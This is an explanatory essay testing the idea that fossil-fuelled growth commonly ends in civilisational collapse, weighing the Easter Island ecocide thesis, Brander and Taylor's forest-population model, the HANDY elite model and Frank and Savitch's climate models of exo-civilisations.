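# Is fossil-fuelled industrial growth a common way for technological civilisations to fail? The evidence from Easter Island and other Polynesian societies

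## What is the claim, and how did Easter Island become evidence for it?

Some astrobiologists, economists and writers on the long-term future argue that a technological species will tend to grow on a rich source of energy until it damages what it depends on, and then decline. On Earth that source has been coal, oil and gas. If they are right, fossil-fuelled growth is a failure mode (a recurring way for a type of system to break down) that many technological civilisations would share. Nobody has observed a second technological civilisation, so they look to small societies that used up their resources. Their standard example is Easter Island in the south-east Pacific, whose Polynesian name is Rapa Nui. Its Polynesian inhabitants, the Rapanui, carved hundreds of giant stone statues and lost nearly all their forest.

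### Overshoot, carrying capacity and collapse

The worry that growth will outrun resources is much older than concern about the climate. In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that population tends to multiply while food production rises only by steady amounts, so population outgrows the food supply. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons applied the idea to fuel, proposing that British industry would outgrow its coal supply. The archaeologist Joseph Tainter's *Archaeology of Overshoot and Collapse* (2006) traces the idea from Jevons to William Catton, whose book *Overshoot* (1980) put it in ecological terms.

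Carrying capacity is the largest population an environment can support indefinitely with a given technology and way of life. Overshoot happens when a population or its consumption grows beyond what its resources can sustain. This is possible because people can live for a while off accumulated stocks. If a forest grows back by 100 trees a year, people can still fell 150 a year until the standing trees run out.

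Tainter suspects that the words "with a given technology" make carrying capacity a moot concept for humans, who can raise the limit by irrigating, fertilising, clearing more land or inventing something. Adam Frank, an astrophysicist at the University of Rochester, points out in Scientific American's *Alien Anthropocene* that the limit can also fall, because a civilisation tends to degrade its planet as it uses the planet's resources to increase its numbers. Comparing a population with a fixed limit is therefore not enough to diagnose overshoot.

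"Collapse" has two senses, and writers switch between them. One is a large, rapid loss of population. The other, which Tainter prefers, is a rapid loss of social, political or economic complexity, for example when chiefs lose their authority and nobody organises big building projects. The geographer Jared Diamond defined the word in his book *Collapse* (2005) to cover either or both. The difference matters on Rapa Nui because if the Rapanui gave up their statues and their chiefs but kept their numbers, they collapsed politically, and even a perfect record of the island's population would not show it.

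### Three claims that travel together

The argument about technological species contains three claims, and each could be true without the next:

- (a) Growth on fossil fuels tends to overshoot.
- (b) Overshoot tends to end in collapse.
- (c) This holds for technological species in general, and not just for humans.

Claims (a) and (b) could both be true even if most fossil-fuelled societies escape collapse, because each claim describes only a tendency. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two-thirds of fossil-fuelled societies overshoot and two-thirds of those collapse. Then only four in nine fossil-fuelled societies would overshoot and collapse.

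Testing whether fossil-fuelled growth tends to overshoot requires an estimate of what an industrial society can sustain, made without using evidence of what later happened to it. Otherwise the argument is circular, because the decline is used to prove the overshoot that is supposed to explain it. More than one independent case would also help, but there is arguably only one. Britain, Japan and Brazil industrialised at different times, but they trade with one another and share an atmosphere.

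To test whether overshoot leads to collapse, researchers would need to choose a set of societies that overshot, without regard to how they ended, and count how many collapsed. A collection of famous ruins cannot provide that count. Tainter complains that Diamond seems to have looked for places where bad things happened and where he could construct a plausible environmental reason. Tainter's own survey found no confirmed archaeological case in which overpopulation or mass consumption degraded resources and brought a society down. He accepted that two Mesopotamian states probably overshot and collapsed, but he blamed rulers who demanded more from farmland that was already failing. He adds that people depleted the large animals in many parts of the world, apparently without causing any collapse.

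These findings count against claim (b) as a general rule, although Tainter's standard is strict. He excludes the Maya and the Anasazi of the American Southwest because drought helped cause their collapse, and a modern decline could easily have similar contributing causes.

We have no sample of technological species in general, so the case has to rest on physics or on the lack of signals from other civilisations. Frank argues from physics. In *Alien apocalypse*, a 2018 University of Rochester article, he says that the laws of physics require any young, energy-intensive civilisation to have some feedback on its planet. That is hard to dispute, but it gives the claim only limited support, because the size of the feedback and how well the inhabitants cope with it depend on the planet and on them.

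The argument from silence starts with the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that nobody has seen another civilisation although the galaxy is old and has many planets. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Haqq-Misra and Baum, 2009) cites estimates that a spacefaring civilisation could spread through the galaxy in 1 to 100 million years. The galaxy's disc is about 10 billion years old, so there has been ample time. The paper proposes that intelligent species cannot sustain exponential growth, so those that grow fast collapse or slow down, while those that grow slowly have not reached us yet. It cites Easter Island as an example of a population that declined after depleting its resources.

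A broader idea is the Great Filter, the economist Robin Hanson's name for whatever step or steps make it unlikely that lifeless matter will give rise to a civilisation that spreads through space. The hard step might be far in our past, such as the origin of life, or it might still be ahead of us, for instance if industrial species tend to wreck their planets.

*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) argues that anyone who explains the silence by unsustainable growth must name a mechanism that makes fast-growing civilisations collapse inevitably, and must also say why it prevents them from colonising the galaxy. It notes that innumerable collapses on Earth have not yet permanently checked humanity's growth in numbers and energy use. That standard is right for explaining why we see no alien civilisations, because a single exception could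 spoil the explanation. But to be a *common* way to fail, unsustainable growth need only bring down a good share of civilisations, and we can't tell from the silence whether it does.

### Two ways fossil fuels could undo a society

Jevons feared that industry, and the population that depends on it, would grow to a size that only cheap coal could support, and that the cheap coal would then run out. The other danger is the waste, chiefly carbon dioxide, which builds up in the air, warms the planet and damages harvests, water supplies and coasts while plenty of fuel is still in the ground.

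Fuel shortage and global warming are different dangers, though people often mention them together. A newly discovered coalfield postpones the shortage, but burning its coal adds carbon dioxide and makes the warming worse. The warning signs also differ. Scarcity raises the price of a fuel, and neoclassical economists expect the higher price to reward whoever finds a substitute. Tainter does not think this can be relied on for ever, but he grants that Malthus and Jevons have so far been wrong. Carbon dioxide has no price unless a government sets one, and much of the damage comes long after the burning. Frank worries mainly about warming, and in particular that a civilisation might switch to solar power too late.

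Easter Island is a rather poor example of the waste problem. The Rapanui burned no fossil fuels. Their forest was a renewable stock, meaning that it regrew at a rate that depended on how much of it was left, and the usual story is mostly about running out of trees. The story is closer to Frank's concern when writers add that clearing the trees eroded the soil, so the island could feed fewer people.

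### Polynesia and Rapa Nui

Polynesia is a vast triangle of ocean with Hawai'i, New Zealand and Rapa Nui at its corners. Its settlers came by canoe, in stages. According to *Human Settlement and Landscape Anthropization of Remote Oceanic Islands*, sailors from Taiwan colonised the Philippines around 3000 BCE, and their successors reached the Bismarck Islands, near New Guinea, by 1500 BCE and Tonga and Samoa by about 950 BCE. The eastward movement then stopped there for nearly two thousand years.

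Sear, Allen and colleagues (2020), in *Human settlement of East Polynesia*, looked in lake mud for evidence of when that pause ended. On Atiu, in the southern Cook Islands, they found chemical traces of human or pig faeces from about 900 CE, followed by signs of burning and soil erosion over the next two centuries. Voyagers then reached the most remote parts of the region, including Rapa Nui, between about 1150 and 1300. Sear and colleagues suspect that a long drought helped to push people east from Samoa and Tonga, but geneticists and linguists have challenged that origin, as Sear acknowledges in later work. People went on trading between islands after settling them, and *Genetic characterization of populations in the Marquesas Archipelago* calls the sea they crossed a "liquid highway".

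The islands they found differed greatly. Some were coral atolls with little fresh water or soil. At the other extreme, New Zealand had abundant water and large flightless birds, called moa, to hunt. However, the National Library of Australia's *Environments, innovations and horticulture* notes that its temperate climate limited the crops that Polynesians traditionally grew.

Rapa Nui is a volcanic island of 164 square kilometres, roughly the area of Liechtenstein. It is too far south for a coral reef, and Tainter counts only 126 species of fish around it, against about 1,000 around Fiji. It lies more than 1,900 km from the nearest inhabited island and 3,700 km from South America, according to *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas* (Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues, 2024). The same paper dates the arrival of Polynesians to about 1250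 at the latest. The first recorded Europeans, a Dutch expedition, came in 1722. The Rapanui therefore had about five centuries to settle the island, raise the statues and clear the forest before the Dutch came.

### How the island became a parable

In 1992 the archaeologist Paul Bahn and the pollen specialist John Flenley published *Easter Island, Earth Island*, whose title compares the island to the planet. They argued that the island, once heavily forested and now bare, must have suffered a man-made ecological catastrophe. In NZSM, a New Zealand science magazine, Flenley said that one could probably find the same story elsewhere, and he likened it to the Club of Rome's computer model, which forecasts famine and war as the world's population rises and its resources shrink. The linguist Jacques Guy reviewed the revised book in *El Gigante is a huge letdown on return trip* (Times Higher Education,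 2004) and observed that the pair had toned down their doomsday warning to the rest of the planet.

Diamond brought the story to a far larger public. *Easter's End* (Diamond, 1995) drew on new excavations of the island's vanished plants and animals, and presented the story as a warning as well as a wonder. In 2004, he wrote in The New York Review of Books that the Rapanui were as isolated in their ocean as humanity now is in space, and had nowhere to flee when trouble came. In *Collapse* (2005), he called Easter Island "as close as we can get to a 'pure' ecological collapse". This is the ecocide thesis, the claim that the Rapanui destroyed their own environment and so caused a population crash before European contact.

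*The Anthropocene Generalized* (Frank, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2018) then drew partly on Easter Island to write simple equations for an exo-civilisation (a hypothetical technological civilisation on another planet) and the planet it lives on. In Futurism's *Maybe We Haven't Found Aliens Because They All Died From Climate Change*, Frank says the island is a useful example because it is "often taken as a lesson for global sustainability". That explains why he would pick a famous case, but it doesn't show that the case is sound.

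The history behind the model was also out of date. In the University of Rochester's account, people arrived between 400 and 700 CE, and the population peaked at 10,000 sometime between 1200 and 1500 before falling to about 2,000 by the eighteenth century. According to current dating, the island was empty or barely settled in 1200, the earliest date given for that peak.

The population crash itself is now in serious doubt. In *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience* (2021), DiNapoli, Crema and colleagues analysed the island's radiocarbon dates and found that the population grew fairly steadily until Europeans arrived. Moreno-Mayar and colleagues sequenced the genomes of 15 Rapanui from past centuries and rejected the hypothesis that the population fell severely during the 1600s.

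### One island or many

Even if the ecocide thesis were right in every detail, one failed island would show only that a society can strip its environment and collapse. We could not infer that societies usually do, especially since writers chose the island because it was a striking failure. If the Rapanui instead lost their forest without a fall in population, then deforestation does not always cause a crash, but it might still do so more often than not.

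To find out what usually happens, we would want to compare many islands with similar people, crops and tools. In a review of the archaeologist Patrick Kirch's 1984 book on Polynesian chiefdoms, Cox and Janetski described the ideal experiment in human ecology as sending people of one fairly uniform culture to islands that differ in size, latitude, height, temperature, water and reefs, then observing what happens to the people and the islands. The settlement of Polynesia came close to this experiment.

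Rolett and Diamond (2004), in *Environmental predictors of pre-European deforestation on Pacific islands*, began by contrasting societies such as Easter Island and Mangareva, which in their view contributed to their own collapse by felling their forests, with others that kept their trees and survived. Schenk, Neuhäuser and colleagues, in *Predictors of pre-European deforestation on Pacific islands*, have since re-analysed the data for 67 islands. Both teams set out to predict deforestation, so their data can show how often islanders cleared their trees and on what kind of island. Showing whether the people of the cleared islands then usually declined would also take a population history for each island.

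## How does a growing society overshoot its resources?

In *The Simple Economics of Easter Island*, Brander and Taylor (1998) showed how people who live off a forest could seriously damage it before their numbers level off, even though they eat less well as it shrinks. The two economists treated the Rapanui as predators and the island's forest and soil as prey, and adapted the equations ecologists use for wolves and rabbits. Most later models of the island build on theirs.

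### Two equations

The model follows two quantities through time, which it counts in decades. S is the stock, meaning the forest and soil taken together, and L is the number of people. The stock changes by the amount that grows back minus the amount that people take:

dS/dt = rS(1 − S/K) − abLS

K is the largest stock the island can hold, and r is the rate at which a small stock regrows without crowding. The term in brackets slows regrowth as the stock approaches K, so a full forest does not grow and a half-full one grows fastest. In the harvest term, a measures how easily a person can gather the resource, and b is the share of working time people spend gathering it. Harvest also depends on S, because a day's work brings in less when the stock is small.

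The population changes at a rate that depends on how much each person harvests:

dL/dt = L(n + f·abS)

Here n is the growth rate the population would have with no resource, which is negative because people would die out. The quantity abS is one person's harvest, and f measures how strongly a bigger harvest raises births or lowers deaths.

Nobody in this model owns the forest or plans ahead. People take what is worth taking today and ignore how that reduces later harvests. Economists call this situation open access.

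| Symbol | Meaning | Brander and Taylor's value |
|---|---|---|
| r | regrowth rate of the stock | 0.04 per decade |
| K | largest possible stock | 12,000 units |
| a | ease of harvesting | 0.00001 |
| b | share of labour spent harvesting | 0.4 (so ab = 0.000004) |
| n | population growth without the resource | −0.1 per decade |
| f | response of population growth to harvest | 4 |

The figure for K only sets the units. The others are estimates, some of them loose.

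### A worked example

The population holds steady when n + f·abS is zero, which happens at a stock of S\* = |n|/(f·ab) = 0.1/0.000016 = 6,250 units. The stock holds steady when the harvest equals the regrowth, which requires a population of L\* = (r/ab)(1 − S\*/K) = 10,000 × 0.479. This imaginary island can therefore support about 4,790 people indefinitely.

If 40 settlers land on an island with a full stock, their numbers grow by about 9 per cent a decade, doubling roughly every 75 years. They hardly affect the forest for the first three centuries, but then the harvest becomes large and the stock falls quickly. People still eat well enough for births to exceed deaths until the stock has fallen to 6,250 units, so the population passes 4,790 and keeps growing until then. By that point, about 10,000 people are taking roughly 250 units a decade from a stock that regrows by only 120.

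The overshoot happens because births and deaths depend on how much of the stock is left, not on how fast it is disappearing. A forest that is half gone feeds people equally well whether it is shrinking or stable.

Brander and Taylor assumed that settlers arrived around 400 CE, as archaeologists then believed. The simulated population reaches about 10,000 around 1300, and the stock hits its lowest point near 1500. The population then drops to about 3,800 in 1722, when the Dutch came, and 3,400 in 1774, when James Cook visited. For comparison, they cite estimates of 3,000 and 2,000 people for those years. Both simulated figures are below the sustainable level of 4,790, so the population undershoots that level after overshooting it.

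It is debatable whether this is a collapse. The simulated island loses about two-thirds of its people, but the decline takes nearly five centuries and averages roughly 0.2 per cent a year. Merico (2017), in *Models of Easter Island Human-Resource Dynamics*, reviewed some 30 articles in this field and complained that none gave a working definition of collapse.

### When the population overshoots

Other values can give a smooth approach to the steady state. To find out which, suppose the stock is a small amount s above S\* and the population a small amount l above L\*. The two equations then simplify to:

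dl/dt = f·abL\*·s

ds/dt = −abS\*·l − (rS\*/K)·s

Differentiating the second and substituting the first gives a single equation for the stock:

d²s/dt² + (rS\*/K)·ds/dt + |n|r(1 − S\*/K)·s = 0

This is the equation for a weight on a spring, moving through a thick liquid. The middle term is the drag, and here it comes from the regrowth of the forest. The last term is the pull back towards the resting point. A weight swings past its resting point if the square of the drag is less than four times the pull. After dividing both sides by r, the condition is:

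r(S\*/K)² < 4|n|(1 − S\*/K)

With the paper's values, S\*/K is 0.52 and the system oscillates whenever r is below about 0.71 per decade. The paper's r is 0.04, far below that limit. Close to the steady state, one full swing takes almost 1,500 years and is about a fifth as large as the swing before it. The condition strictly applies only to small departures from the steady state, and the settlers start far from it, so Brander and Taylor relied on simulations for the size of the first boom.

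Models in which the population swings up and down imply that the population would eventually recover after a decline. In *Agroecology of an Island Economy*, Wolcott and Conrad consider this wrong for an island whose population peaks and then declines permanently, and they built alternative models without these swings.

Surprisingly, if people become twice as good at harvesting, so that a doubles, the sustainable population drops from 4,790 to about 3,700, and the system oscillates for any r below about 4.4. More efficient harvesters can survive on a thinner forest, so they deplete it further, and a thinner forest regrows less.

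### Slow palms and fast palms

Polynesians altered the environment of almost every island they settled, so Brander and Taylor needed to explain why only Rapa Nui, as they understood its history, had boomed and crashed. They attributed the difference to the island's palm, and found no reason to think the Rapanui had unusual tastes, tools or birth rates. They identified the palm as the Chilean wine palm, which needs about 40 to 60 years to bear fruit even in ideal conditions. The coconut palm and the Fiji fan palm, common elsewhere in Polynesia, need only seven to ten.

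They translated the difference into a regrowth rate of 0.35 per decade for the faster palms and reran the model with nothing else changed. The population then peaks at 42,245 and settles at 41,927. It still overshoots, as the condition above requires, but by less than 1 per cent. They reckoned that even at a rate of 0.15 or 0.2, the fall would be too small for archaeologists to detect.

This explanation is elegant because a single measurable difference accounts for both outcomes, but it is also fragile. Brander and Taylor describe their conversion of fruiting times into regrowth rates as plausible but very rough. Moreover, r has to represent the whole food supply, including crops and fish, which may not have grown back at the same rate as palms. The model's long-run population is also proportional to r, so switching to the faster-growing palm makes the same island support nearly nine times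 as many people, or about 255 per square kilometre. Field evidence is needed to test whether palm growth really distinguished the islands that kept their populations from those that did not.

Brander and Taylor also applied the model to the twelve "mystery islands", which Polynesians settled but had left or died out on before Europeans came. In the model, no population can last if K is below S\*. All but one of these islands were small, so Brander and Taylor suggested that their resource stocks had been too small to sustain a population. But the model makes each person's harvest depend on the total stock, and on an island half the size but equally thick with trees, a worker should find wood just as easily. Allowing for that would double a and halve S\*, so small size alone would no longer explain why the settlers disappeared. The explanation would have to be that their land was poorer or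 that they were too few to survive bad luck.

### Institutions, conservation and substitutes

Brander and Taylor recognised that societies sometimes protect a shared resource, and that differences in institutions might explain the contrast between islands just as well as differences in palms do. They doubted that the Rapanui could have protected their forest, because someone who planted a palm would rarely live to benefit and the forest never shrank by more than 5 per cent in a typical lifetime of about 30 years. Merico questions whether the Rapanui were so short-sighted. He cites later studies suggesting that about 40 per cent of them lived to between 40 and 55, and notes that they covered fields with stones to keep the soil moist and probably dammed streams to water their crops.

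Foresight might not have saved the islanders. Merico reports that Good and Reuveny (2006), in *The fate of Easter Island*, gave the simulated islanders full property rights and the best possible management over an unlimited future, and still got a similar boom and bust. "Best" here meant the plan that best served the islanders' own preferences, not the one that kept the population stable. When a forest grows by less than half a per cent a year, people who care even slightly more about the present than the future may prefer to deplete it.

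A policy aimed at preventing overshoot does better. Pezzey and Anderies (2000), in *Some Further Economics of Easter Island*, added a tax on the harvest to represent taboos or social pressure, and returned the proceeds to the people. The tax starts as the population nears 4,000, and its rate is capped at 100 per cent. In the original model, this removes nearly all the overshoot. People harvest less while the forest is still plentiful, so the population grows more slowly and never rises far above what the island can support.

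Pezzey and Anderies also corrected an implausible assumption in Brander and Taylor's model, that islanders always spend 60 per cent of their working time on things other than food, such as statues, even when they are starving. They gave everyone a minimum need for the resource, so that hungry people stop carving and harvest instead. This makes the crash worse. With a moderate minimum, the population peaks at about 16,000 and all carving stops for some 500 years. With a higher minimum, the cycles never die away. The tax also has to be much tougher, with a ceiling of about 300 per cent in the moderate case, because hungry people are less willing to cut back.

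A society might also escape by finding a substitute for the resource. Brander and Taylor's islanders cannot, because the model contains no other food. *System Dynamics Implementation of an Extended Brander and Taylor-like Easter Island Model* criticises the convenient formulas common in such models, which fix how easily man-made capital can replace natural capital. If a society can get better at substitution, a model that rules this out will exaggerate the danger. Similarly, Brander and Taylor thought that ignoring technical progress was reasonable for Easter Island but a serious omission for the modern world. They also noted that birth rates fall in rich societies, which would probably allow a population to escape the cycle if its income rose high enough.

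Merico concludes that in all the models where people do not look ahead, collapse is inevitable unless the population grows slowly enough or the resource regrows fast enough. The tax fits this rule because it limits consumption and therefore births. Better ways of growing trees raise r and make the system more stable, while better axes make it less stable.

### Rats and empty land

Forests can also fail to regrow for reasons that have little to do with how much people cut. Polynesian settlers brought rats, which eat palm seeds. Merico reports that Basener and co-workers added rats to an Easter Island model in 2008, and that the result supported the idea that rats could have been the main cause of the forest's decline. In 2011 they let people and rats move around the island, and found that more mobile rats could turn stable coexistence into collapse. In these models, people can lose their forest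 even without cutting trees greedily, because no young trees grow to replace the old ones. Archaeological evidence from the forest is needed to establish how much damage the rats actually did.

*The collapse of ecosystem engineer populations* (Fontanari, 2017) describes a different route to overshoot, which depends on empty land. In the model, settlers turn untouched land into usable land, which slowly wears out and recovers even more slowly. While there is new land to move into, the population climbs far above the level it can maintain. It plunges as soon as the settlers reach the last of the new land, just after its peak. The settlers can use up the untouched land only once, and their living conditions give no sign that it is about to run out.

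### Elites and commoners

Everyone in Brander and Taylor's model is equal. *Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)* (Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay, 2014) divides the population into commoners, who do all the work, and elites, who control the stored food. Its four equations describe commoners, elites, nature and accumulated wealth.

Akhavan and Yorke (2019), in *Population Collapse in Elite-Dominated Societies*, explain why the division between elites and commoners can lead to collapse. The commoners' growth rate depends on Z, the supply of stored food divided by the demand for it. The elites' growth rate depends on κZ, where κ is the number of commoners' rations that each member of the elite receives. If κ is 10, the elites don't go short until the commoners have less than a tenth of the food they need.

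Commoners and elites can't reach a steady state together, because when commoners have just enough to maintain their numbers, elites have more than enough and are still multiplying. Akhavan and Yorke proved that both groups eventually die out, however few elites there are at the start. Their example starts with one elite for every thousand commoners. The elites slowly become a larger share of the population until the commoners can no longer feed themselves, and everyone dies even though the wild food is growing back. Without elites, the same society settles into an equilibrium.

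The proof is sound, but its assumptions are restrictive. The elites never work, and no one changes class. In a real famine, elites might lose their privileges to a revolt or start working. The proof also assumes that the better-fed group always grows at least as fast as the other, so it does not cover a rich class with small families. SESYNC's *New Model Shows Moderate Resource Use & Reduced Economic Inequality Are Keys*, a statement from the research centre where Motesharrei worked, describes a sustainable steady state in HANDY for societies that avoid both extreme inequality and over-depletion. Equality prevents the collapse that elites cause, but an equal society can still overshoot, as Brander and Taylor's islanders do.

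### A history that no longer fits

Brander and Taylor chose parameter values for their model that were consistent with what they knew of Polynesia and that roughly reproduced the island's past. They took the match as tentative support for their theory. But current dating puts the settlement several centuries later than they assumed, and the population crash is in doubt.

If the model's 40 settlers land in 1250, as the new dates suggest, and every other value stays the same, the island has about 2,600 people in 1722 and their number is still rising. That is close to the 3,000 that Brander and Taylor quoted for that year, and it involves no crash. But about nine-tenths of the model's stock is still there, whereas the real island had lost its forest. To fit both the late settlement and the loss of the forest, the model would need much faster population growth or a cause of deforestation other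 than a growing harvest.

The model would also be easy to adjust, which is another reason for caution. Merico describes a 2015 model that he and Gunnar Brandt based on the version with rats. By changing seven values within fairly small ranges, they could reproduce an early collapse, a stable society that fell only after Europeans brought diseases, or a long, slow decline. Because the model can fit all three histories, we cannot use it to determine which one happened. Merico warned that if late settlement and a steady population of around 4,000 proved correct, every model built on an abrupt collapse would be "spectacularly ill-posed".

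A population can overshoot a slowly regrowing resource if it responds late to changes in the supply, whether or not the Rapanui did so.

### A fuel that does not regrow

Coal and oil form over geological ages, so r is effectively zero for them. *Mathematical Model of Easter Island Society Collapse* (Bologna and Flores, 2010) gives every resource a "renewability ratio" and sets oil's at zero. In its model, a society is doomed if even the smallest viable population uses the resource faster than it regrows, which is always the case with oil.

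A society can use a forest indefinitely if it takes no more than the regrowth, but coal does not regrow, so no rate of burning it can last. Setting the regrowth rate r to zero in Brander and Taylor's equations represents this case. The stock can then only fall, and the sustainable population L\*, which is proportional to r, is also zero. With the other values unchanged, the population peaks at about 6,700 and then declines towards zero, leaving over a fifth of the stock too thinly spread to live on.

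This does not mean that an industrial society must die out when its coal runs out. The simulated people die out because n is negative, which means they have nothing else to live on. If they could switch to sunlight or uranium in time, their population need not fall when the fuel runs out. The equations also leave out waste, so they can represent Jevons's fear of a fuel shortage, but representing Frank's fear of warming would require a model that includes the climate.

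## Do models of other planets show fossil-fuelled growth ending in decline?

Brander and Taylor's model of Easter Island includes the loss of forest but not warming caused by the islanders. In 2018, Frank and colleagues modelled a civilisation linked to the state of its planet, a variable that the University of Rochester describes as something like the average temperature. The population grows by harvesting a resource, and the harvest degrades the planet and lowers its carrying capacity.

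The team built three versions of the model. The first has a single resource. The second adds a less harmful one, as solar power is to oil. In the third, the planet can also pass a point after which it keeps changing even if the civilisation stops contributing to the change.

In the mildest outcome, a steady state, population and temperature rise and then level off. In a die-off, the population exceeds the carrying capacity and then shrinks to a much lower steady level. Frank told Scientific American that in some runs nine in ten people died before the population steadied. In a collapse, population and carrying capacity both fall sharply, and the population approaches zero. A delayed collapse happens after the civilisation has switched to the cleaner resource and seems to have recovered.

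According to Popular Science's *Could astrobiology research convince us to fight climate change?*, which of these outcomes occurs depends largely on how quickly the civilisation switches and how sensitive the planet is. A prompt switch on a less sensitive planet leads to a steady state. The delayed collapse happens when the civilisation switches after the planet has passed its tipping point.

Vice reported that the die-off was the most common outcome, and quoted Frank as saying that in many models as much as 70 per cent of the population died. But how often an outcome appears depends on the settings the team chose to try, and nobody knows which settings are typical of real planets. Frank told Scientific American that the team was not trying to say that any particular history was bound to happen on any particular planet.

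Frank defends modelling something nobody has seen by pointing to the Higgs boson, which physicists proposed in 1964 and detected only in 2012. The comparison works better for the planets than for their inhabitants, because scientists can check their understanding of climate against Mars, Venus and Titan but have only one example of how a technological species breeds, burns fuel and reacts to danger. *Earth as a Hybrid Planet* (2017), an earlier paper by Frank and two colleagues, adds to his argument from physics an estimate that feedback like ours must have occurred elsewhere unless the odds of an energy-intensive civilisation are below one in 10²² per habitable-zone planet.

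If the Easter Island story that partly inspired the model is wrong, the equations still follow from the model's assumptions, but the model loses its best-known example.

### Adding a climate

Frank told Popular Science that he next wanted "a real, honest to god climate model". Savitch, Frank and colleagues (2021) used a fairly simple one in *Triggering A Climate Change Dominated "Anthropocene"*, which balances incoming sunlight against outgoing heat in bands of latitude and averages the result. They examined whether other civilisations would burn fuel and bring on something similar to the Anthropocene, a proposed geological epoch in which humans are a dominant force for change on the planet.

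Its population N follows this equation:

dN/dt = min[N·R₊, R₀(N_max − N)] − N·R₋

R₀ is the natural growth rate before industry, and N_max is the carrying capacity. The first term adds people. It takes whichever is smaller, the growth that technology allows or the growth that the remaining room allows. The second term removes people as the planet warms. The two rates are:

R₊ = R₀(1 + (P − P₀)/ΔP)

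R₋ = R₀((T − T₀)/ΔT)²

P is the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, T is the average temperature, and a subscript zero marks their starting values. The model uses the rise in carbon dioxide as a measure of technical progress, so burning fuel speeds up growth at first. ΔT is the civilisation's temperature tolerance, the amount of warming at which the extra deaths equal the natural growth. At twice that warming, the extra deaths are four times as great.

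Carbon dioxide rises in proportion to the number of people:

dP/dt = C·N

The climate model then converts P into a temperature. Savitch and colleagues began their Earth run in 1820 with 1.29 billion people. Savitch (2020), an undergraduate thesis on the same model, lists the other inputs.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for Earth |
|---|---|---|
| P₀ | carbon dioxide in 1820 | 284 parts per million (ppm) |
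| N_max | carrying capacity | 20 billion people |
| R₀ | natural growth rate | 0.5 per cent a year |
| ΔP | extra carbon dioxide that doubles the growth rate | 30 ppm |
| ΔT | temperature tolerance | 5 °C |
| C | carbon dioxide added per billion people | 0.275 ppm a year |

With these values, the simulated population and temperature follow the real ones closely for two centuries. This is a weaker test than it seems, because Savitch and colleagues adjusted the death rate and the emissions per person until the curves matched. They chose the tolerance of 5 °C because it is typical of the warming that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change considers, and the figure of 30 ppm is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

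The historical record also provides little test of the part of the model that produces a decline. At 1.5 °C of warming, the extra deaths come to (1.5/5)² × 0.5, or about 0.045 per cent of the population a year. That would be very hard to detect in population records, so a good fit to history cannot show whether 5 °C would stop growth. *Anthropocene-Generalized* (Savitch, Frank and colleagues, 2020), an earlier draft, gave Earth a capacity of 10 billion people and assumed that 5 °C of warming would add 3.6 per cent a year to the death rate, seven times as much as in the published version.

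The assumed link between fuel and births is also doubtful. Birth rates fall in rich societies, as Brander and Taylor noted, but in this model every extra 30 ppm adds half a percentage point to population growth until the planet starts to fill up.

### Growth time and climate time

Whether warming stops a civilisation before it fills its planet depends mainly on a ratio that Savitch and colleagues call γ (gamma). It divides the time a population takes to grow by the time a full planet takes to warm beyond what the civilisation tolerates:

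γ = (1/R₀) ÷ (ΔT/(D·C·N_max))

D is the climate sensitivity, here the warming from each extra ppm at the start. For Earth, the growth time is 1/0.005, or 200 years. Twenty billion people would add 5.5 ppm a year. In the 2020 draft, D is about 0.0088 °C per ppm, so these emissions would warm the planet by 0.049 °C a year, and the warming would reach 5 °C in about 103 years. Dividing 200 by 103 gives 1.94, the paper's value for Earth.

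If γ is well above 1, the climate changes before the population can reach carrying capacity. If it is well below 1, the planet fills up first. Dividing the capacity by γ gives a threshold population, the number of people who would use up the tolerance within one growth time:

N_max/γ = R₀ΔT/(D·C)

For Earth this is 20/1.94, or about 10 billion. (The paper's appendix misprints the fraction upside down, but the thesis has it right.)

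The threshold doesn't depend on the carrying capacity, but γ does. If Earth's capacity were 10 billion, as in the draft, the threshold would still be about 10 billion but γ would drop to 0.97. That would put Earth on the borderline instead of clearly on the climate-limited side, even though its atmosphere and its people's emissions were unchanged. The classification therefore depends as much on estimates of how many people the planet could feed as on climate science.

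### Other orbits and other atmospheres

Savitch and colleagues next moved their Earth nearer to the Sun or farther away, and changed its starting carbon dioxide. They kept Earth's capacity and emissions per person. Four of their examples show the range, with the threshold worked out from γ:

| Distance from star (Earth = 1) | Starting carbon dioxide | γ | Threshold population | Peak in the simulation |
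|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.974 | 9 ppm | 181 | 0.11 billion | about 0.02 billion |
| 1.021 | 284 ppm | 2.66 | 7.5 billion | 10.5 billion |
| 1.029 | 5,500 ppm | 0.25 | 79 billion | 17.8 billion |
| 1.06 | 24,000 ppm | 0.09 | 222 billion | 19.7 billion |

The innermost planet starts at the same temperature as Earth but gets more sunlight, so it needs very little carbon dioxide to stay warm. This makes it fragile, because warming depends roughly on the proportion by which carbon dioxide rises. In 200 years, 110 million people would add about 6 ppm, which would hardly matter on Earth but is about two-thirds of this planet's initial amount. Its population peaks at around a thousandth of the carrying capacity. Savitch and colleagues compare this to serious climate change arriving in Victorian England, and a civilisation at that stage might well have no substitute for coal.

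On the two outer planets, the air already holds so much carbon dioxide that the same emissions raise the level by only a small proportion. The population gets close to 20 billion before warming has much effect. Distance matters mainly because it changes how much carbon dioxide a planet needs to stay warm. When the team moved the planet but kept its carbon dioxide at 284 ppm, γ barely changed. These examples suggest that the dividing line, γ = 1, lies between 700 and 1,000 ppm.

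The threshold is only a rough guide. The population of the second planet peaks above it, and that of the first well below.

The team then covered the habitable range more fully, using 100 distances and starting temperatures, and excluded planets that would need more than 5,000 ppm. Only the outermost orbits at each temperature had a γ below 1. On most of the planets, warming stopped growth before the population approached carrying capacity, which the paper calls a climate-dominated Anthropocene. Most populations then lost a fifth of their people within a few centuries, and some on the hotter inner planets did so within decades.

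The speed of the decline depends partly on the speed of the growth before it. If the climate worsens before fuel has increased growth much, the decline takes about 0.7 of a growth time, or 140 years at Earth's growth rate. If fuel has greatly accelerated growth, the decline can be faster. Savitch and colleagues place Earth in the second group and write that "the more technology props a civilization up, the harder they end up falling". Where γ is below 1, the decline takes roughly the growth time divided by γ, which is about 800 years for the planet with 5,500 ppm.

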